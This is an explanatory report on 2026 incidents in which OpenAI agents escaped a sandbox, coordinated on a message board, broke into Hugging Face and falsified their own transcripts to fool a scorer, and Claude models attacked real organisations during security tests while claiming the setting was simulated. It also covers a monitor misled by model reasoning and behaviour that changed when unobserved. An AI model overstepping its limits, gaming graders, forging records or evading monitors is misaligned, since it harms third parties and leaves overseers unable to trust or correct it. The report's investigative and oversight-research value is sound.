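On 20 July, OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the technical report it published in August. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the network name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the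 OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its responsibility by asking a victim to cancel credentials that the victim had already cancelled.

The evidence was good because two companies with different interests had collected it separately. The server name alone would have been weak evidence, because whoever attacked Hugging Face might also have broken into OpenAI, or planted the name to frame it, as the hackers behind the Olympic Destroyer malware did to Lazarus. But the credentials and the account matched in both companies' records, and OpenAI was admitting something that damaged it, unless the publicity was useful as marketing.

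OpenAI publicly named itself as the culprit five days after the disclosure, whereas charges in the Olympic Destroyer case took thirty-two months. The House bill and the senators' questions came after OpenAI had named itself, so they were at least aimed at the right company.

Only OpenAI could establish most of the rest. Hugging Face's log recorded incoming commands, but not the agents' instructions, their reasoning or the safeguards OpenAI had switched off for the test. OpenAI (2026) identified the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable unreleased research model. The research model later turned out to account for about 95% of the agents.

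The agents' instructions matter most for deciding who chose the attack. Each agent was told to break into a particular practice target through one specified flaw, and warned that any other method would fail. Nobody had ordered an attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, given it hacking tasks, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. On the scale used for the matplotlib dispute, the case falls somewhere between "primed" and "unintended".

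### The signs OpenAI had before the attack

The trouble had begun in May, during training, when OpenAI accidentally gave some agents tasks they could not complete because a file was missing or inaccessible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared an internal service for installing software and began leaving one another notes there. OpenAI's report describes what its staff noticed over the next two months.

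| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission, partly by using one another's notes | An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control, took the service offline and blocked the known weaknesses |
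| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and got online again | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It adds that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not see the significance of the messages between agents in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

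The announcement of 21 July mentioned none of the earlier signs. It said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true of the alert on 19 July. Readers would have pictured a sudden escape, but staff had investigated the same sort of behaviour twice in the previous month. The omission may not have been deliberate, since OpenAI had known of its role for only a day and called its findings preliminary. Still, OpenAI chose when to tell the public what had happened in May, and did so on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference.

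### How the account grew and changed

OpenAI published its report on 26 August, and outside investigators published their own the same day. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

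The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when one agent decided that its task was impossible and left a message asking for ideas. It was probably right. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, though they were meant to be. More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours. When the attack took off on 11 July, over 90% of the agents already using the board joined in.

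The account of the motive also changed. OpenAI first said that the models broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. An AI classifier sorted 100 agents that had joined at the busiest time by their main motive. It labeled about 60% as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as looking for solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

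The agents were also wrong about the scorer. Well before the attack, they had found a way to produce the right answer for any task. But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by a forbidden method. OpenAI had not set up such a check. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without attacking Hugging Face.

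Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside what they were allowed to attack. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) report at the end of July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and stayed out. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

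OpenAI dated its updates, and Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes do not mean public reporting has failed, because a dated correction preserves what each company knew and when. He is right, though an accurate update can still leave readers with the wrong idea. On 28 July OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. Its August report added that on 19 July a different internal model, from the same family as its next release, Astra, had used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. The two statements are consistent because they concern different companies' networks, but few people who read only the July statement would have guessed what the August report added.

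### The terms of the outside inquiry

The three investigators made three two-day visits to OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the records. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

OpenAI set the period they could examine as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, when virtually all the transcripts they read were made. OpenAI said it started the period on the day a model first gained administrator control of the shared service and ended it with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's account supports the end date. But the period excluded the activity an internal team saw on 26 May and the break-in to OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

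The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators did not look into how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had handled the incident. They could not query the research model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each set of records.

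Three people could not have read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

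Sol made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies, but they wrote, "We cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied". They had good reason to worry, since other copies of the same model had just spent days knowingly helping agents cheat.

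### What changed when fuller records arrived

For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They suspected that many were missing, so they took random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only a minority of those agents. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30% of the activity.

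On 3 August the investigators asked for a broader set of records but offered to publish without it if they could explain the gap. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying it would take too long to assemble everything. It changed its mind after seeing their second draft, and on the third visit it handed over 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the selection rule was simply to include any ExploitGym agent whose transcript showed contact with the main message board during the attack period.

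The new set passed the same check. Of 100 random messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author. They concluded that the agents in the new set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the board's activity, because many had small gaps. The check is good, but it compares two sets of records from OpenAI, so it would not reveal an agent missing from both.

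Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" on this last visit. They had mistaken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, for a stage in a joint project, when it was part of the names of two agents. One of these agents had founded the board, and the other organised the work of hundreds of agents. The investigators also learned that agents had falsified their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If OpenAI had kept to the agreement of early August, the public report would have been honest and clear about its limits, but it would have lacked one of the most important findings.

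Selecting records by searching for signs of an intrusion turned up agents that had attacked Hugging Face but missed many others whose work explained why the attack happened, because such a search finds only what the searcher already knows to look for. It is still a natural way to begin an investigation, and nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone.

### Records that the agents had falsified

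Agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined (at least 96 of about 1,300). They did so while developing ways to convince the automated scorer that they had solved their tasks by the permitted method. The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were all small tests and easy to spot. The researchers found none that an agent had used to pass its task, and only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to hide anything from people.

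Careful falsification would be harder to find. The investigators thought it unlikely that they had missed much of it, because they would have expected to see some moderately skilled attempts between the crude tests and a perfect forgery. This argument is sensible, but Sol did most of the searching and missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had falsified its record. The investigators therefore expected the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%.

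Agents also tried to erase earlier entries from their transcripts, but apparently had not succeeded by 13 July. What happened after that is less certain. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of its systems to edit the board fairly easily. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

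Crash investigators seldom have to worry that the subject of an investigation has altered the record. The NTSB could trust the recorder in the Texas Tesla because the driver could not rewrite its data before the car hit a tree. A transcript is the closest thing AI has to such a recorder, and in this case some of the agents under investigation had learned to change it. They were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist, but false entries mislead human readers just as well.

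The agents openly discussed their forgeries in the same transcripts they were falsifying. They did so in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which they seemed to assume the scorer would not read. The investigators found no attempt to disguise this reasoning. An agent that falsified its actions without mentioning it in its reasoning would be much harder to catch.

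### How independent the inquiry was

Jackson and Ford give OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders and call the three investigators some of the most respected people in their field. But they object that the company, with money and reputation at stake, "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". OpenAI also decides what to do about the findings, and the same will be true of the next incident.

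OpenAI could also remove anything non-public from the inquiry's report. It withheld some details about how it had trained and used the research model, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase other passages. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI's own report reveals even less. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes it for quoting essentially none of the models' or staff's reasoning word for word.

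METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They disclosed that this had influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. The NTSB, by contrast, can investigate a crash without the carmaker's goodwill.

Even so, the inquiry was worth much more than a company's investigation of itself. The investigators contradicted OpenAI's first account of the motive, pressed for records until they had most of them, and published the flaws in their own work. By contrast, Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise paid to examine its conduct, interviewed no regulators. The investigators called their answers preliminary and said they were less confident than they would be about a simpler incident. They also thought they could not have done the job in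 the time they had without AI help.

The inquiry's evidence is strongest on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, where the message board, the transcripts and Hugging Face's account broadly agree. It is much weaker on what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand and why they restarted the tests, because the inquiry did not cover those questions. The public has little information on them besides OpenAI's report. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

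Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that nobody should have to rely on companies to bring in outsiders or share data voluntarily. Fifteen state attorneys general had already instructed OpenAI in August to preserve all materials related to the attack, as Gravestein (2026) reports in *The Great Misalignment*. The instruction was worthwhile because containing an attack can destroy the evidence of it. On 6 July, while dealing with the earlier break-in, OpenAI had replaced the shared service with an empty copy, which wiped the old message board from the live system. The company says it preserved the original storage. The investigators saw no messages and only one transcript from the ten days before the replacement.

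## Anthropic's test incidents: when a model's explanation was taken as the cause

OpenAI's admission that its models had attacked Hugging Face led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to start searching its own test records on 23 July 2026. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and when Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July, it gave this as the reason they attacked. It revised that explanation six weeks later.

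### The account of 30 July

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to retrieve hidden data from a practice target. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with almost the same name and broke into the company's database. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost its assigned target, broke into another company's system and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

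Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called these cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test, and alignment means a model reliably acts as its developers intend. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been misinformed about their internet access and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. If so, the main remedy was to close the internet connection.

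This explanation suited Anthropic because it put most of the blame on a configuration mistake and set the company apart from OpenAI, whose models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. Anthropic was also reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to. No outsider could offer a competing account, since the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for the same reason, so its decision to disclose them counts in its favour.

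The July post included some evidence against its conclusion. Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026. Anthropic reported this and said the model's conduct fell short of ideal, but still treated the stated belief as sincere.

### A wider search and a different cause

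The first review relied on AI agents to search 141,006 test runs and missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while assembling records for an inquiry by METR, which had also sent investigators to OpenAI. The inquiry had therefore improved the evidence before it began. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, failed to end the task and then broke into a third party's machine.

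Anthropic next widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, most of which had nothing to do with security tests. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic already knew of all four when it began this wider search, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the search had been needed to find them.

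On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and recklessness as preliminary causes and listed questions it had not yet answered. In its full assessment on 9 September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had kept pursuing their tasks even when this could cause harm.

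The configuration mistake is still part of the explanation, because Anthropic believes none of this would have happened in a properly sealed environment. But the mistake explains only how the models reached real systems, not why they attacked them.

### Restarting a model with altered evidence

Anthropic's main test of cause was resampling, which works as follows:

1. Choose a point in the transcript, such as the moment just before the model committed to its plan.
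2. Keep the record up to that point, but alter a piece of evidence in it. A researcher might add a sign that a website is real, for instance.
3. Restart the model from there many times. For longer reruns, another AI model makes up the replies that websites and other tools would have given.
4. Count how often the model takes the harmful action, and compare this with restarts from the unaltered record.

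effect of the evidence = share of altered restarts with the harmful action − share of unaltered restarts with it

If a model attacks because it thinks the target is fake, evidence that the target is real should make attacks much rarer, so the result should be well below zero. A result near zero suggests that the attack did not depend on the belief. No one has to decide what the model "really" believes, which Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about. Crash investigators have no comparable test. The NTSB could drive a matching Tesla to the scene in Texas, but it could not have the same driver repeat the trip a hundred times.

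| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Acted outside the exercise in about 45% of restarts, roughly the same as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a registration record for a business several years old | Contact with the real company went from 69% to 67% |
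| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | Contact fell to 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Research model | Made the real company look fictitious | Stopped in no restarts, compared with 5.5% before |
| Research model | Began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | Stopped in every restart |

The Mythos 5 results were the strongest evidence against the July account. In the restarts behind the table's first row, the added signs made the model write that its target might be real far more often (88% of restarts, up from about 11%), but they barely changed its conduct. What it wrote about the simulation was therefore a poor guide to why it acted. The July account was partly right, since the model mostly stood down when told outright that the host was real. Even then, in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

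Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the system was real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each item from the incident on its own, they classified 79% of the items as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic suspects that momentum was partly responsible. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

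Opus 4.7 had written all along that the company was real, so further proof that it was real didn't change the model's behavior. The model assumed that it had permission, and signs that it lacked permission did change its behavior. When researchers asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

Anthropic's most hopeful finding in July came from the research model. The company said the three cases fitted a pattern of more advanced models responding better, though it wanted more testing. But when researchers restarted the model at the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.49). If the same bias persisted throughout, it might never have stopped.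 Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Anthropic has not resampled the fourth incident. It is less worried about that one because the model tried eight times to give up.

### Would newer models do the same?

Resampling starts from a record in which a model has already misbehaved, so it cannot show how often models misbehave. To measure this, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, and ran its models on it from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious software, in 82% of runs. The rates for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%. Several older models had rates between 21% and 39%, so Mythos 5 looks like an exception rather than part of a steady trend.

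These rates come from an exercise run by an AI auditor that actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, so they do not describe ordinary use. Anthropic does not know how often real work presents the same conditions. In every harmful run, the model had also written that something about the situation was fake, and this time it was right. A headline saying that Claude attacks strangers 80% of the time would wrongly present provoked behaviour as spontaneous.

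A separate incident provides some outside evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own security exercises. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project.

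*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), the institute's own inquiry, used a similar method. The researchers edited the summary that the model relies on when its record grows too long. With sixteen edits indicating that the stranger was a real person with no part in the exercise, Mythos 5 continued its attack in every simulated restart, even though it usually said attacking would harm a real person when asked directly. It still attacked in three of 25 restarts after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". These results are more worrying than Anthropic's finding that a plain statement mostly stopped the model.

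Järviniemi and colleagues also give the best argument that the reasoning was biased and not just poor. They listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument that models made about whether the stranger was real. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes support one conclusion and sometimes the other, but every invalid argument the researchers found supported the one that let the model carry on.

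The institute's results for newer models were much better than Anthropic's. In its 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The two sets of results differ partly because Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity. The newer models also recognised more often that their alignment was being tested, so the institute could not tell whether they had improved or had noticed the test. Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, but neither test gives a reliable rate for the newer models.

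### How the model's reasoning misled a monitor

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One of its systems uses a Claude model to review transcripts after the event for sabotage and unusually reckless acts. This monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated and the activity as permitted. Anthropic's staff had made the same mistake in July. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

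Hiding the reasoning from monitors would not solve the problem, because the same system caught the research model only when the model wrote about the harm it had done. A better approach is to review the actions with and without the reasoning and investigate when the two verdicts differ. In Anthropic's tests, its newer monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

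The same weakness applies to the search of 481 million transcripts, because Claude also did the second stage of that review. The search found the Mythos 5 incident again, which is reassuring, but it could have missed a case with more persuasive reasoning.

Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence or evade oversight, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The record of what the models did is therefore probably reliable, unlike some transcripts in the OpenAI case, which agents had falsified. But Mythos 5's answers to later questions depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not see. Anthropic considers the effect small, but it is another reason not to rely on a model's own explanation to establish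 the cause of an incident.

The other evidence is also limited. AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all. Tools for reading a model's internal activity found signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats these findings as weak support at most.

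### What the revision changes for policy

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training, but it identified one decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Employees found the version without this practice much more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out that training a mistake. In July most of the blame had gone to a faulty test environment, but by September some of it had moved to this product decision.

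A legislator who relied on the July account would probably have written rules for test environments and the companies that build them. Those rules would have been useful but would not have covered how developers train models or what they check before release. No government appears to have adopted a rule based on that account in the forty-one days before Anthropic revised it, so there was no capture. The guidelines proposed in the Stop Rogue AI Act could address either cause.

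### METR's inquiry

METR had apparently not published its findings on the incidents by early December 2026. Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight weeks, which the two could extend. The terms are better than those OpenAI offered. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic said in July that METR would also be able to run the models involved. The UK institute is also giving METR its transcripts. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* on a broader arrangement that lets METR's researchers use internal systems much as employees do.

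METR has published two other assessments of Anthropic since then, but neither is the incident inquiry. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic had written in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, although METR was free to disclose the removal. The incident inquiry could face the same problem, because Mythos 5 probably behaved worse than other Claude models because of how Anthropic trained it, which is also what a competitor would most like to know.

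## The charge that AI companies stage or exaggerate incidents

Most of what the public knows about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models comes from the two companies. Both sell AI models, and a story about a model hacking a real company advertises the model's abilities. Some critics therefore suspect AI companies of staging or exaggerating frightening incidents to impress customers or to obtain rules that hurt competitors.

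The charge combines three claims. A company might have invented an incident. It might have exaggerated a real one, for instance by overstating how much the AI did without help. Or it might have blamed the AI for a real incident to keep scrutiny off its managers. An independent victim can confirm that an incident happened, but is much less help in exposing a slanted account, because such an account may contain no false statements.

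### The hacking campaign of November 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They built software that split each attack into small technical tasks for Claude, and they told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive tests.

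Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter online summary, it called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". The full report supports a weaker claim. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final theft of data. In one example, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that took Claude one to four hours, and in that time decided to break in. On the scale used for the matplotlib dispute, people had ordered these attacks and approved the main steps.

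Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the campaign more cautiously than the announcement did. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he said that people had built the software, which was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI, but called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

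Anthropic's summary also got the speed wrong at first, saying that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", so the original figure was hundreds of times too high. But Anthropic volunteered that Claude had often overstated its findings and had claimed to hold credentials that did not work. Someone inventing a story to advertise Claude would probably have left that out.

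### What outsiders could check

Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as network addresses) that let other organisations recognise the same attacker. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without these indicators, defenders could not tell whether the campaign had hit them too. The security researcher Daniel Card called Anthropic's report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated.

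Other companies had published more. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* notes that a month earlier the security firm Volexity had released indicators in its report on another hacking group that it believed was using AI. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. Some outsiders could therefore test the account, but none appears to have published a confirmation.

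The case against China also rests largely on Anthropic's word. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Anyone who wanted to frame China could have kept the same hours, so this pattern is as easy to fake as the copied header in Olympic Destroyer. Klein said he had other evidence that he could not reveal. China rejected the accusation, according to the headline of The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

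Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that the hackers may have been the ones seeking attention. She found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could have used a private one, and concluded that "they did want to be seen", perhaps as a message to Washington. This is speculation, and the hackers may have thought Claude was the best tool. But the dispute over Anthropic's honesty leaves out the possibility that a company could truthfully report an incident that somebody else had staged for it to find.

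Little independent confirmation has followed. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, repeated the account under oath to two House subcommittees in December 2025. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" group, but it cites the same source for nearly every technique, so it adds little independent evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic described further misuse of Claude, including a Russian-aligned campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. These cases make the first one more plausible, but the reports come from the same company. The attack on Hugging Face went further than anything Anthropic had described, because no person chose the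 target, but it is better evidence about the models of 2026 than about those of 2025.

Still, Anthropic is very unlikely to have invented the campaign. The company said it had notified the authorities and affected organisations, any of which could have contradicted it. Graham would also have committed a crime by lying to Congress. The charge of exaggeration is fair against the announcement but much weaker against the full report, which described the human role in some detail.

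### Who wanted which rules

After the announcement, Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports his theory that Anthropic wanted strict rules that would drive out open, downloadable models. Such rules are a real threat to open models. Anthropic caught the hackers by watching how they used Claude, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot see what its users do. LeCun also had an interest, because Meta had released open models.

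One test of his theory is what Anthropic requested. Less than two weeks after the announcement, the House Homeland Security Committee invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. In its letter, the committee praised the disclosure and called the incident "a significant inflection point", according to CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign*. Graham appeared at the hearing. In his opening statement, in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he asked for expanded government testing of models, better sharing of threat information, and investment in AI tools for defenders. He also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese government.

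Graham did not ask for restrictions on open models in that statement. However, the chip controls would have hindered Anthropic's Chinese competitors, some of which publish open models, and Anthropic sells the tools for defenders. His requests suited the company, as most companies' requests to Congress do, but they fell far short of regulating open models out of existence. The hearing does not appear to have produced a law.

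David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) dates the accusation to 14 October, a month before the hacking report came out, though it is sometimes quoted as if it were about that report. Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). His charge is about lobbying and is not evidence that anyone staged or exaggerated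 a particular incident.

If Anthropic did hope to steer regulation by frightening people, it could not control the result. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most powerful models, and the company had to take them offline for everyone, including its own staff. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. This does not clear Anthropic of the motive, since a strategy can backfire, but a company planning further scares would have to consider that risk.

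Some critics on the other side think companies use fear to avoid regulation. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in 2023 did not observe one themselves. He thinks the executives probably noticed that the message worked rather than planning it in secret. Sacks and Kayser-Bril could each be right about different companies. But if critics count both asking for rules and opposing them as proof of a cynical motive, they cannot test for that motive by looking at what companies ask for.

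### The AI Kill Switch Act

OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act the next day. They formally introduced it on 23 July, according to the bill's official text (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

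As Klonick describes it, the bill covers companies with $500 million in AI revenue and applies to models trained with at least $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to report safety incidents and be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

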